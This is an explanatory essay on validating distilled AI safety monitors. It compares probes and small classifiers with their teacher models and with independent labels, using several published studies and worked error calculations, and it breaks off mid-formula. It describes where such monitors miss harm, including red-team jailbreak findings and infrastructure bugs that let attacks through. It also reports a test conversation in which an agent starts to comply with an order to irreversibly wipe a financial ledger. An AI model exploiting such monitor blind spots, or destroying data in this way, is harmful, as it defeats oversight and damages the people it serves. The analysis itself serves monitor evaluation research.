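# Validating distilled safety monitors: agreement with the teacher model versus ground truth

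## What is a distilled monitor, and what would it mean to validate one?

A distilled safety monitor is a small classifier that screens an AI system's traffic for harmful content, trained to copy the verdicts of a larger, more expensive model. The large model is called the teacher, the small one is called the student, and training the student on the teacher's outputs is called distillation. AI companies want such monitors because a chatbot or coding agent handles far more text than people could read or a large model could affordably check. The monitor looks for requests such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and for answers that give that help. When it flags an exchange, the company can block the answer, steer the AI system towards a refusal, or send the exchange to a slower, more careful check.

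Some small monitors are trained without distillation. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an older method, in which people curate thousands of safe and unsafe examples by hand to train a classifier. Distillation replaces most of that work with labels from a teacher model. This makes labels plentiful, but the student learns what the teacher labels as harmful, which may differ from what is harmful.

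Validating a monitor means checking that it does its job well enough to rely on. One way is to compare the student's labels with the teacher's, which is easy because the teacher can label as many test cases as needed. The other is to compare the student's labels with ground truth, which is whether each case is harmful under the policy, as determined by something other than the teacher. This takes much more work, but it is the comparison that bears on safety.

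### From a written policy to a working monitor

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a whole pipeline of this kind. Its monitor, the Iris Cyber Probe, guards Beam, a large language model from Reflection AI. In one test conversation, a simulated user tells an AI agent that it is resuming a billing "offboarding" run and asks for an inventory of what it will wipe. Some turns later, the user tells it to overwrite the ledger database with random bytes so that nobody can recover the contents. The request sounds like routine maintenance, but carrying it out destroys financial records.

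The pipeline starts from a policy that separates harmful use from harmless use. When the team built its scenarios, it treated purely defensive work, such as writing patches, as always harmless, and goals such as spreading a worm or stealing credentials as always harmful. Penetration testing and network scanning count as harmful only when someone uses them to attack. Much of the difficulty comes from these cases, because the same commands can serve either purpose.

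Next the teacher applies the policy. The teacher here is an LLM judge, a large language model that decides whether a text meets a written criterion. It first divides each conversation into chunks, each holding one request, action or explanation. For each chunk, it then works through a fixed graph of questions about the policy, using the preceding conversation as context and making several model calls. If an answer is uncertain, the judge answers narrower questions or follows both branches. It labels a chunk only if every branch ends in the same verdict. The training set contained 1,041,072 labelled chunks from 52,387 conversations, and the judge labelled 233,735 of the chunks harmful.

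The student is a probe that reads Beam's internal activations, the long lists of numbers that Beam's layers compute as it processes each token (a word or part of a word). The probe takes 5,120 of these numbers from one layer, reduces them to 64, combines them with a running summary of the conversation so far, and outputs a harm score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the probe's roughly 350,000 parameters until the scores are high in chunks that the judge labeled harmful and low in the others.

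The student never receives the policy itself. OpenAI notes that a traditional classifier likewise "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from what the labelled examples have in common. So if the judge consistently passes some type of harmful request, nothing in the training data marks that as a mistake.

Someone has to choose the threshold that turns the score into a verdict. Alfano and colleagues set theirs by limiting the share of harmless conversations flagged in a calibration set. With a limit of 1%, the probe caught 65.0% of the harmful chunks in the test set; with a limit of 5%, it caught 93.1%. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, instead chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors. They gave a weight of 50 to a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 to a missed attack, and 2 to a false alarm on a legitimate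 cybersecurity question. A monitor's results therefore mean little unless its threshold is also reported.

The probe scores tokens as they arrive and can raise an alert partway through an answer. In the offboarding conversation, its score stayed below the alert threshold at the request for an inventory, then crossed it at the order to overwrite the ledger and again as the agent began to comply. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that classified each chunk in a single call under the same policy, flagged neither the order nor the agent's response to it.

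### Hard labels, soft labels and two kinds of student

A hard label is a yes or a no, which the training software stores as 1 or 0. A soft label is a probability, such as 0.7. The usual training loss accepts either. For a label $y$ and a student's score $p$, it is

$$-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p).$$

The loss keeps falling as $p$ rises towards 1 when $y=1$, but it is lowest at $p=0.7$ when $y=0.7$. The student therefore learns to reproduce the teacher's confidence as well as its verdict. This gives the student more information about borderline cases, but all of that information comes from the teacher. If the teacher gives a harmful request a probability of 0.05, the training target is 0.05.

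It is unclear how much the choice between soft and hard labels matters in practice. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for Anthropic's Claude models on soft labels from a larger classifier they had fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. Training on hard labels from their synthetic data pipeline gave similar performance. But the soft and hard labels came from different sources, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using soft labels.

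The student is usually either a small language model fine-tuned to classify text or a probe, which is a very small classifier that takes the guarded model's activations as input. The language model runs separately from the system it guards and can in principle classify the traffic of any model. A probe needs access to the guarded model's internals, and developers have to fit it to that particular model. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), the simplest probe has 5,377 parameters and the largest of three has about 1.4 million.

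*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) provides a simple example of distillation into a probe. The teacher is Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model built to classify content as safe or unsafe. It labels prompts and the answers to them, and the probe, a logistic regression on the answering model's activations, learns to predict those labels.

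### Why not run the teacher on everything?

The main reason to distill a monitor is cost. Kramár and colleagues point out that checking every interaction with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost of running the system. Using a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to filter the inputs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet still raises that cost by about 25%, according to Cunningham, Peng and colleagues in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning, in which a model works through the policy step by step, took as much as 16% of total compute in some launches. A teacher that makes several calls for each chunk, like the one behind the Iris probe, would cost more than a single-call check.

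*Constitutional Classifiers++* works out what a probe saves. Take a linear probe that multiplies every activation in every layer by a weight and adds up the results. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, the paper assumes $L=46$ layers with $d=4{,}096$ activations each. Every weight needs one multiplication and one addition, so the probe needs

$$2Ld = 2\times 46\times 4{,}096 \approx 377{,}000$$

operations per token. A separate language model with $N=4$ billion parameters needs about $2N$, or 8 billion. The ratio is roughly 21,000 to 1. The exact layer counts hardly matter here, since a probe twice the size would still be some 10,000 times cheaper. The saving comes from reuse: the guarded model has to compute its activations anyway in order to answer.

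However, serving a model takes more than arithmetic. When Alfano and colleagues ran their probe on the same chips as Beam, with 64 simultaneous users, output fell by 4.8%. Running the probe on an extra chip of its own cut the loss to 0.6%.

Many developers use a cascade, in which a monitor that needs little compute screens everything and escalates some cases to a stronger model. In the final system of Cunningham and colleagues, a probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system then decides using a weighted mix of the two scores. In a month-long trial on live traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) likewise puts activation probes at the lowest level of the company's internal monitoring, with a model-based reviewer above them. A cascade makes the student's misses more serious in one respect, because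 a harmful case that the first stage clears never reaches the stronger model.

### Recall, precision and the base rate

Research on monitors often uses four measures. Recall is the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, and the base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful.

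Precision depends heavily on the base rate, so it is easy to misread. The Iris probe's test set held 2,828 conversations with harmful content and 3,454 without. At the looser threshold, the probe flagged 94.1% of the harmful conversations (about 2,660) and 5.44% of the harmless ones (188), for a precision of about 93%. As an illustration, if one real conversation in a thousand were harmful, a million conversations would include 1,000 harmful ones and 999,000 harmless ones. At the same rates, the probe would flag 941 of the harmful conversations and about 54,300 of the harmless ones, and its precision would drop below 2%.

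That estimate is pessimistic, because the harmless conversations in the test set were harder than ordinary use. The probe flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, which would put precision at about 14% for the same base rate, so most flags would still be false. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues assume that harmful inputs are a negligible fraction of production traffic. The low base rate also makes recall hard to measure. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 would contain only about ten harmful ones.

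All of these measures require each case to be labelled as harmful or not. For the Iris figures, the labels came from the same judge that had labelled the training data, so "recall" there means the share of cases the judge labelled harmful that the monitor flagged.

### Four kinds of case

With yes-or-no verdicts, every case falls into one of four cells.

| | Student right | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|
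| **Teacher right** | Both right: they agree | Only the student wrong: they disagree |
| **Teacher wrong** | Only the teacher wrong: they disagree | Both wrong: they agree |

Comparing the student with the teacher shows where they agree and disagree, but it can't separate the cases both models got right from the cases both got wrong. A harmful case that both models pass as harmless is a shared miss. A student could match its teacher on every test case and still let through every attack that the teacher lets through.

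The disagreements are mixed too, since either the student or the teacher may be wrong. Treating the teacher's verdicts as the truth counts every disagreement against the student, including those where the student was right. Alfano and colleagues found signs of this. In conversations that contained some harm, their probe flagged 21.0% of the chunks that the judge, which served as the teacher, had labelled harmless, compared with 0.80% in wholly harmless conversations. Many of the flagged chunks they read from the first group appeared to be harmful after all, which suggests that the judge had missed them. They give no count, so the judge's error rate remains unknown.

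Reviewers can use disagreements between the two models to decide where to look. They have no such signal for shared misses, which are mixed in with a very large number of harmless exchanges that both models correctly passed. The Iris evaluation also omits from the table any chunks on which the judge's branches conflicted. These chunks, presumably among the hardest, have no label and so count neither for nor against the probe.

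### What can serve as ground truth

To distinguish cases where both models are right from cases where both are wrong, a developer needs labels from another source. Those labels can contain some errors, but the errors should not fall on the same cases as the teacher's. Occasional careless human labels make an estimate of recall less precise, but a reference that misses the same kinds of cases as the teacher hides the errors the test is meant to find.

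The most direct option is to have experts in the field read each case and apply the policy. Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity specialists curate and label short attack prompts, along with harmless questions that resemble attacks, but they suspect that labelling errors account for some of the poor results in their tests. Labels from raters without special training can also reflect the raters' biases. *Undercurrent* (2026), which demonstrates software for deploying probes, gives this warning about the public set of human-labelled comments it uses to train its example.

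A developer can also construct cases whose status is known in advance, for instance by telling an attacking model to pursue a forbidden goal. This yields many harmful examples, unlike random sampling. But the label describes the goal, and the conversation may turn out differently. Alfano and colleagues note that a harmful objective can still produce a refusal, so they had their LLM judge label the resulting responses. Kramár and colleagues had a model rewrite attack prompts as stories, which could make a malicious prompt benign, so they used an automated rater to check that the answer was harmful. These fixes are sensible, but they make the reference labels depend on a language model's judgment again.

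Constructed cases may also be easier than real ones. At the stricter threshold, the Iris probe flagged 92.1% of the conversations the judge labeled harmful in the team's synthetic campaign, and 72.7% of those in deployment data.

Finally, there are real outcomes, such as a break-in, a fraud, or an account that investigators tie to a criminal group. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies from operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, across seven areas of harm. Such evidence can establish what a user was really doing, which the text of one exchange often cannot. But the report covers only operations that Anthropic found, so a monitor that catches all of them could still miss many others.

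## What are deployed cheap monitors checked against?

A monitor's reported recall means little unless the reader knows who labelled the test cases. For several recent monitors, the developers have published enough to show who labelled the training data, who labelled the test data, and how independent the two labellers are. Labellers are independent if they do not tend to make mistakes on the same cases. Few of the tests below fully meet that standard, though some come much closer than others.

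### One judge for training and testing

The Iris Cyber Probe is the clearest case of a monitor scored against its own teacher. The same judge, using one version of the cyber policy, labelled all the data, including conversations that Alfano and colleagues obtained from two vendors, Handshake and Gray Swan. The team also used the judge's labels to search 648 probe configurations and to set the alert thresholds, so those steps could not reveal the judge's mistakes either.

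The judge reached no verdict on 99 of the roughly 117,000 requests and responses originally in the test set, and 80 of those 99 were user requests from deployment data. Leaving out so few cases can't have changed the results much. The small number is weak evidence that the judge is accurate, because it shows only that the judge's different lines of questioning rarely led to conflicting verdicts.

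At its looser threshold, the probe caught 93.1% of the chunks these labels marked as harmful. Among the three general-purpose language models, Kimi K3 caught 72.7%, GLM-5.3 Flash caught 60.6%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash caught 52.0%. Each language model read the conversation up to a given chunk and scored that chunk from 0 to 100 in a single call. Their prompt spelled out the policy in 42 detailed criteria.

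Part of that gap comes from the thresholds. The team set them so that each monitor would flag about 5% of harmless conversations, but the probe flagged 10.8% of harmless chunks and Kimi K3 flagged 7.2%. A fairer comparison uses the area under the curve of recall against false positive rate, counting only false positive rates up to 10% and rescaled so that guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The probe still leads on that measure, by 0.884 to 0.781.

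But the comparison favors the probe, which had learned from a million of the judge's decisions, while the language models had only the written policy. Where the judge departs from the policy or settles a point the policy leaves open, only the probe could have learned to match it. Alfano and colleagues also note that their probe can beat a single-call classifier "without surpassing the more elaborate labeling workflow" that trained it.

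It is unclear how much of the probe's lead comes from this advantage, but most of the lead disappears when whole conversations are scored instead of chunks. On whole conversations, the probe caught 94.1% of the harmful cases and Kimi K3 caught 92.6%, with similar false positive rates (5.4% and 5.9%). So Kimi K3 usually flagged the same conversations as the judge and differed from it mainly over which parts were harmful. Some of those differences are surely Kimi K3's mistakes, but others may reflect the judge's conventions about what counts as a harmful chunk, which a model trained on its labels would learn.

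A second experiment shows that the form of the training labels matters. The team trained pairs of probes that differed only in their labels. One probe in each pair was trained on chunk labels and the other on a single label per conversation. In the first pair, the chunk-trained probe scored 0.900 at picking out harmful requests, while the conversation-trained probe scored 0.641. At picking out harmful conversations, the conversation-trained probe scored slightly higher, 0.958 to 0.947. In the other two pairs as well, the probe trained on the kind of label used in a test outscored the other probe on that test.

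Even the conversation-level figure needs some care, because it counts a flagged harmful conversation as a detection when the first alert comes before any chunk that the judge labelled harmful. Of the 2,660 harmful conversations that the probe flagged, the first alert fell in the first chunk labelled harmful in 1,586, later in 795, and earlier in 279. Those early alerts could be false alarms that happened to land in a harmful conversation, early warnings, or responses to harm that the judge missed.

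The appendices describe only one human check on the judge, the reading of flagged chunks mentioned in the previous section. None of those chunks could be a shared miss, because the probe had already flagged them. To find shared misses, someone would have to read chunks that both the probe and the judge had passed, and the paper reports no such reading. Its error bars don't account for shared misses either. The team calculated the standard error on the 93.1%, half a percentage point, by resampling conversations while keeping the labels fixed. This method accounts for chance in which conversations ended up in the test set, but it assumes that every label is right.

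The paper's findings on training data are useful for building such a probe, but they too are based on agreement with the judge. Agreement kept rising as the team added labelled chunks, with no clear plateau at one million. It also depended on where the chunks came from. A probe trained only on conversations from the team's synthetic campaign scored 0.698 on deployment and vendor data, while one trained on a similar number of chunks from mixed sources scored 0.836.

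### The Iris probe under other labels

Alfano and colleagues also ran three tests with labels from other sources. The first used 1,000 requests for help with catalogued attack techniques and 750 harmless security questions that a cautious model might wrongly refuse, all from CyberSecEval, a set of security benchmarks from Meta. The benchmark's design determines each label, so the Iris judge has no influence on it. The scores below use the same measure as before, the area at false positive rates up to 10%.

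| Monitor | Main test set, labelled by the Iris judge | CyberSecEval, labelled by design |
|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 0.884 | 0.867 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.781 | 0.877 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.756 | 0.889 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.769 | 0.893 |

All three language models overtook the probe, but by small margins. With standard errors of about 0.01, the difference between the probe and Kimi K3 could easily be due to chance. The larger change was in the language models' scores, which rose by 0.10 to 0.13 while the probe's fell by 0.02.

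The judge's labels may have made the probe look better than it was, but the labeller was not the only thing that changed. CyberSecEval consists of single requests, whereas the main test set consists of long agent sessions, with a median length of about 19,000 tokens. Language models may find isolated requests easier, and the probe was trained mostly on long sessions. Having experts relabel a few hundred chunks from the main test set would separate the two explanations, since only the labeller would change.

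The second outside test is the most informative about real attacks. It used Shade, an adaptive automated attacker from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses. Shade made 15,507 attempts to get Beam to carry out 88 harmful behaviours, and Gray Swan's own judge classified 1,282 of them as successful. The Iris team then replayed the successful attempts through the probe, which flagged 1,171 before Beam began to answer and another 24 during the answer, or 93.2% of the successful attempts. With the probe, the share of all attempts that succeeded without an alert fell from 8.27% to 0.56%.

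That recall, measured against a different labeller, is almost the same as the 93.1% on the main test set. It counts whole attacks rather than single chunks, so the match may be a coincidence, but it's some reassurance that the main result is not purely a product of the judge. However, the misses were unevenly spread. Before monitoring, at least one attack had succeeded for 77 of the 88 behaviours, and for 16 of those at least one success still got through, which is all an attacker needs. Shade also had no feedback from the probe, so it couldn't search for attacks that would evade it. Gray Swan had supplied some of the agent conversations in the training set, so its style of attack may not have been new to the probe.

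The third test covered false alarms on the 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, which the team treated as harmless. The probe flagged about 18 of them, Kimi K3 one, GLM-5.3 Flash none and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash three. The comparison is rather unfair to the probe, because it could raise an alert at every token while the language models scored each session as a whole. Still, as with CyberSecEval, the language models raised fewer false alarms than the probe when the judge's labels were not the reference.

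### Red-teaming and live traffic

Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* on labels from a larger classifier but did not use that classifier's verdicts to score the tests. They first assembled about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and kept only those from red-teamers whose work had never been used to train a classifier.

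A rubric determined whether an answer was harmful. For each question, language models listed key points based on answers from a model without safeguards. Further model calls counted how many of those points a given answer contained. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's. By this standard, about 1.4% of attacks got past the best version of the probe.

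This grader is much more independent of the teacher than the Iris judge is. The teacher has to recognise harm in any form, while the grader works from a rubric listing what a harmful answer to that particular question would contain, so it could catch a disguised answer that the teacher would pass. But the grader is still a language model and may miss some of the same disguised answers. It would also miss an answer that was dangerous in a way the rubric didn't list.

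Cunningham and colleagues then had paid attackers test the full cascade, offering up to $35,000 for a single method that would draw detailed answers to eight target questions. They counted a method as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it worked on more than five of the eight. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, the attackers found one such method, which took 30 hours to discover. No method worked on all eight questions.

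Red-teaming has one great advantage as a check on a distilled monitor. An attack that fools both teacher and student succeeds just as well as one that fools only the student, so a shared miss counts as a failure. Its weakness is that successes are rare enough to make the rates imprecise. The company's earlier system had 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, or about 0.019 per thousand, compared with 0.005 for the new one. If the new system were no better than the old, 198,000 attempts should have turned up about

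$$198 \times 0.0187 \approx 3.7$$

vulnerabilities. Treating attempts as independent, the chance of finding at most one would be $e^{-3.7}(1+3.7)$, or roughly 12%. The improvement is likely but not certain. The company had also changed the rewards and replaced half of the questions between the two campaigns, so the rates are not strictly comparable.

The result also depends on who is attacking. Participants in the paid programme found no method that worked on all eight questions against an intermediate version of the system, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found such methods with considerable effort and automated tools. The same paper reports that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure sometimes let attacks through. Comparing a classifier's verdicts with labels would not have found those bugs, even if the labels were perfect.

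The other major check was the month-long shadow deployment, a trial on live traffic in which the system flagged 0.05% of queries. That figure requires no labels, and it caps the false positive rate at barely more than 0.05%, even if every flag was a mistake. But it doesn't measure how many harmful queries the system missed, since a monitor that never flagged anything would score 0% and miss them all.

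### Test cases that an earlier classifier selected

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham and colleagues trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, which Claude 3.5 models wrote from a document setting out permitted and forbidden content. One of the two sources of harmful test prompts was a set of about 4,000 prompts that the team made by disguising known dangerous questions about biology. Some of the disguises did not appear in the training data. The labels for these prompts come from the original questions, so they don't depend on a classifier.

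Another 2,500 prompts came from an earlier red-teaming campaign. The team included a prompt only if an existing classifier had judged the model's response to it harmful, so this part of the test set excludes any attack that produced a harmful response the classifier missed.

The effect on recall is easy to work out. Suppose the old classifier catches a share $c$ of harmful cases. Let $r_1$ be the new monitor's recall on those cases and $r_0$ its recall on the ones the old classifier missed. Its recall over all harmful cases is then

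$$r = c\,r_1 + (1-c)\,r_0,$$

but the test measures only $r_1$. With invented figures of $c=0.8$, $r_1=0.95$ and $r_0=0.4$, the test would report 95% when the true recall was 84%. If the two monitors' mistakes were unrelated, $r_0$ would equal $r_1$ and the selection would do no damage. There is some reason to hope for this here, because the old classifier read the model's answers and the new probes read only the prompts. But the study doesn't measure it.

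The team also compared monitors made by retraining only the last layers of a large model with smaller models it had trained in full. On data like the training set, the partly retrained monitors matched the labels noticeably worse than fully trained models that performed equally well on the test attacks. Ranking the monitors by how well they matched labels on more of the same data would therefore have given the wrong order.

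Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the red-teamers had attacked other models without knowing about these probes. They say the classifiers need adaptive red-teaming before anyone relies on the scores.

### Labels from human experts

By contrast, the core training labels for the probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini came from cybersecurity experts instead of a teacher model. The tradeoff is a smaller training set, with 3,175 examples compared with more than a million for Iris.

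The team deliberately made the test data different from the training data. No prompt appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. Ordinary traffic came from one Google product for training and another for testing. The validation set used everyday prompts unrelated to coding, and the test set used only coding prompts. Several types of attack, including very long prompts and known jailbreak techniques, appear only in the test set.

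The two sets contain different data, but experts decided what counted as an attack in both, so the test would not reveal a misreading of the policy that they all shared. The 17,108 jailbreak prompts are variants of the test set's 918 short attacks and inherit their labels, so a mistake in labelling one short attack is repeated in its variants. Another 431 test cases are the attacks rewritten as stories, and their labels also depend on an automated rater.

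Results were much worse against labels that didn't come from a teacher. The probe that the team selected missed 8.6% of short attacks, 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of the rewritten stories. Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6%, 14% and 21%. The probe did better on known jailbreaks, missing 2.4% while Flash missed 8.7%. Their overall weighted error rates are closer, at 2.6% for the probe and 2.0% for Flash, mainly because false alarms in ordinary traffic get most of the weight. These numbers can't be compared directly with the Iris figures because the attacks differ, but they suggest that a probe's recall can vary widely across kinds of attack.

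### Scoring a student against people

The most complete set of comparisons comes from outside AI safety. *SAGE* (Le, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system LinkedIn uses to grade the relevance of search results from 0 to 4 under a written policy. The teacher is GPT-o3, a large OpenAI model, and the student is an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 312,000 of the teacher's grades. Running the teacher costs 92 times as much as running the student, and human graders would cost at least 154 times as much.

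A few hundred cases that LinkedIn's product experts had graded served as the reference. The team measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and treats a near miss as less serious than a large one. If $O_{ij}$ is the share of cases that one grader puts at $i$ and the other at $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share that chance alone would produce, then

$$\kappa = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}|i-j|\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}|i-j|\,E_{ij}}.$$

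Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. For searches for people, the results were:

| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Human expert with human expert | 0.83 |
| Student with teacher | 0.81 |
| Teacher with human experts | 0.77 |
| Student with human experts | 0.73 |

If LinkedIn had checked the student only against its teacher, it would have reported agreement of 0.81, almost as high as agreement between two experts. The figure that matters is the student's agreement with the experts, which was 0.73. Still, a fair number of the student's departures from its teacher must have been harmless or even corrections. The teacher falls 0.23 short of perfect agreement with the experts, and the student falls 0.19 short of perfect agreement with the teacher. If every departure had taken the student further from the experts, its agreement with them would have been about $1-0.23-0.19=0.58$,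 not 0.73. This estimate is rough because it assumes that all three comparisons used the same cases and had similar levels of chance agreement.

The human reference is partly dependent on the teacher, because experts reviewed cases where the teacher disagreed with a human grade and sometimes changed the grade. Many of these corrections were probably right, since Le and colleagues found that the teacher had often identified evidence deep in a long profile or job advertisement that the human grader had overlooked. Correcting the human grades raised the teacher's kappa from 0.67 to 0.71, and further changes, mostly to the policy, brought it to 0.77. But the review covered only disagreements, so it could not catch mistakes that the teacher and the human grader shared. The team also used the same cases to improve the teacher and to score it, which tends to inflate the score.

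LinkedIn then distilled the student into an even smaller model, fast enough to rank live search results for users. This model is two steps removed from the human grades. Le and colleagues report its agreement with the student, a kappa of 0.767, but no comparison with people.

### The cases side by side

The checks OpenAI lists for its internal monitoring are tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming. Recorded incidents, like other records of real outcomes, include only what somebody noticed. How much the audits add depends on whether a person or another model decides which traffic was harmful, and on whether the audits include traffic that no monitor flagged.

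The table covers the systems whose developers describe both sets of labels.

| Monitor and source | Who labelled the training data | Who labelled the test data | Are the labellers independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe, main test: Alfano and colleagues | An LLM judge | The same judge | No |
| Iris Cyber Probe, outside tests: Alfano and colleagues | An LLM judge | Meta's benchmark design; Gray Swan's judge | Largely |
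| *Constitutional Classifiers++* probe: Cunningham and colleagues | A larger classifier | A language-model rubric, applied to human attacks | Partly: a different method, but still language models |
| 2025 Anthropic probes: Cunningham and colleagues | Claude 3.5 models, writing prompts to a specification | Known dangerous questions; an older classifier for 2,500 prompts | Partly: the older classifier's misses are absent |
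| Gemini probes: Kramár and colleagues | Mainly cybersecurity experts | Mainly cybersecurity experts, with an automated rater for some attacks | No teacher for the core data, but similar labellers on both sides |
| SAGE student: Le and colleagues | GPT-o3 | Product experts | Mostly, though GPT-o3 prompted some corrections |
| SAGE live ranking model: Le and colleagues | The SAGE student | The SAGE student | No |

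## What does agreement with the teacher prove?

The Iris probe's 93.1% recall measures agreement with its teacher, because it is the share of the teacher's flags that the probe reproduced. We can use such a figure to put a limit on how many mistakes the probe makes only if we already know how many the teacher makes.

### The error identity

Let $e_T$ and $e_S$ be the shares of cases that the teacher and the student get wrong, respectively, and let $d$ be the share on which they disagree. With yes-or-no verdicts, exactly one of the two models is wrong whenever they disagree. Let $a$ be the share of all cases on which they disagree and the teacher is wrong. The student is then wrong on the remaining disagreements, which make up a share $d-a$ of all cases.

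The student also shares some mistakes with the teacher. These are all of the teacher's mistakes except the ones the student avoided, or $e_T-a$. Adding the two gives

$$e_S=(e_T-a)+(d-a)=e_T+d-2a.$$

Testing the student against the teacher measures $d$. It measures neither $e_T$ nor $a$, because both depend on which verdicts are right. All that's certain is that $a$ lies between zero and the smaller of $d$ and $e_T$, so

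$$|e_T-d|\le e_S\le e_T+d.$$

If the student and teacher never disagree, they have the same error rate, whether that is 1% or 40%. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, makes the same point about experts in general: two who disagree can't both be perfect, but two who always agree could have any score. Each disagreement between student and teacher is a mistake by one of them, so their error rates must add up to at least the disagreement rate, $e_S+e_T \ge d$.

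In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained a small network on only 200 images of handwritten digits, which gave it a test accuracy of about 85%. They then trained an identical network on the first network's outputs for up to roughly 750,000 images. With enough images, the student agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of the test set, and its accuracy stayed at the teacher's level. With ten possible digits, both models can be wrong in different ways, so the exact identity no longer holds, but the bounds do. If the teacher's error rate is 15% and the models disagree on 1% of images, the student's error rate is between 14% and 16%.

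The identity also shows that agreement is higher than the student's accuracy ($e_S > d$) when $e_T > 2a$, which means the student repeats more than half of the teacher's mistakes. If the student repeats fewer than half, agreement understates its accuracy.

A medical example falls just on the favourable side of that line. In the US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), written for test manufacturers, 220 people take both a new test and an older one, and 51 of them have the condition. The tests agree on 211 people (95.9%), but both are wrong on seven of those. Of the nine disagreements, the older test is wrong in eight and the new test in one. The older test therefore makes $7+8=15$ mistakes and the new one makes $7+1=8$. The new test's accuracy is 96.4%, slightly above its agreement with the older test. Anyone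 who treated the older test as the truth would count all nine disagreements as the new test's mistakes, although it was wrong in only one of them.

### A million exchanges

Safety monitors work at much lower base rates. Suppose that a million exchanges include 1,000 harmful ones, and that the teacher and student give these verdicts:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 630 | 450 |
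| Only the teacher flags | 70 | 50 |
| Only the student flags | 0 | 100 |
| Neither flags | 300 | 998,400 |

The teacher catches 700 of the harmful exchanges and raises 500 false alarms. The student disagrees with the teacher on 220 exchanges, so their agreement is 99.978%. The student flags 1,180 exchanges, including 1,080 of the 1,200 that the teacher flags. Measured against the teacher, its recall is 90% and its precision is 91.5%.

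The student does much worse when measured against ground truth. It catches 630 of 1,000 harmful exchanges (63% recall), and only 53.4% of its flags are correct. The identity gives the same number of mistakes as the table. The teacher makes 800 mistakes, the two models disagree 220 times, and the teacher is wrong in 50 of those cases, so the student makes $800+220-2\times 50=920$ mistakes. It repeats 750 of the teacher's 800 mistakes, and these count as agreement, so the agreement rate overstates the student's accuracy.

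Now suppose someone improves the student so that it also catches 100 of the 300 harmful exchanges both models missed, and changes nothing else.

| Measure | Original, against teacher | Original, in truth | Improved, against teacher | Improved, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 63% | 90% | 73% |
| Precision | 91.5% | 53.4% | 84.4% | 57.0% |
| False positive rate | 0.010% | 0.055% | 0.020% | 0.055% |
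| Agreement or accuracy | 99.978% | 99.908% | 99.968% | 99.918% |

A developer who chose between these two students by their agreement with the teacher would deploy the worse one. The improved student is better on three of the four measures and no worse on the fourth when scored against ground truth. Scoring it against the teacher's labels makes it look worse on three and no better on the fourth, because each harmful exchange it catches that the teacher missed counts as a false alarm.

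Overall agreement is a particularly weak measure when harm is rare. A monitor that never flagged anything would disagree with this teacher only on the teacher's 1,200 flags, so its agreement would be 99.88%. The FDA discourages manufacturers from relying on overall agreement alone and prefers separate figures for cases that are positive and cases that are negative on the comparison test. It also asks manufacturers to call the first figure "positive percent agreement" rather than sensitivity, the medical term for recall, unless the comparison test is good enough to be a reference standard.

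Even the separate figures depend on the mix of cases. In the FDA's example, the new test gave a positive result for 90.9% of the people whom the older test had called positive. If the study had four times as many healthy people and both tests behaved exactly as before, that figure would fall to 76.8%, while overall agreement would rise from 95.9% to 97.5%. The older test would give false positives for some of the added healthy people, and the new test wouldn't repeat most of them. So a monitor's recall against its teacher, measured on a test set with many harmful cases, may not hold on live traffic.

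### Why correlated errors inflate recall

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades, because the established test they compare a new one against is rarely perfect. They call the sensitivity and specificity measured this way *apparent*. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom a test clears, or one minus the false positive rate. Valenstein (1990), in *Evaluating diagnostic tests with imperfect standards*, warned that errors in the reference test distort these figures in predictable directions, and that the distortion can be large even when the reference is highly accurate.

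The simplest case to analyse is the one where the two tests err independently once the truth is fixed. Among harmful exchanges, this means that the student is no more likely to miss the ones the teacher missed than any others, and the same goes for false alarms among harmless exchanges. Let $\pi$ be the base rate, $r_S$ and $r_T$ the true recall of student and teacher, and $f_S$ and $f_T$ their false positive rates. The formula that Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, give for apparent sensitivity then becomes

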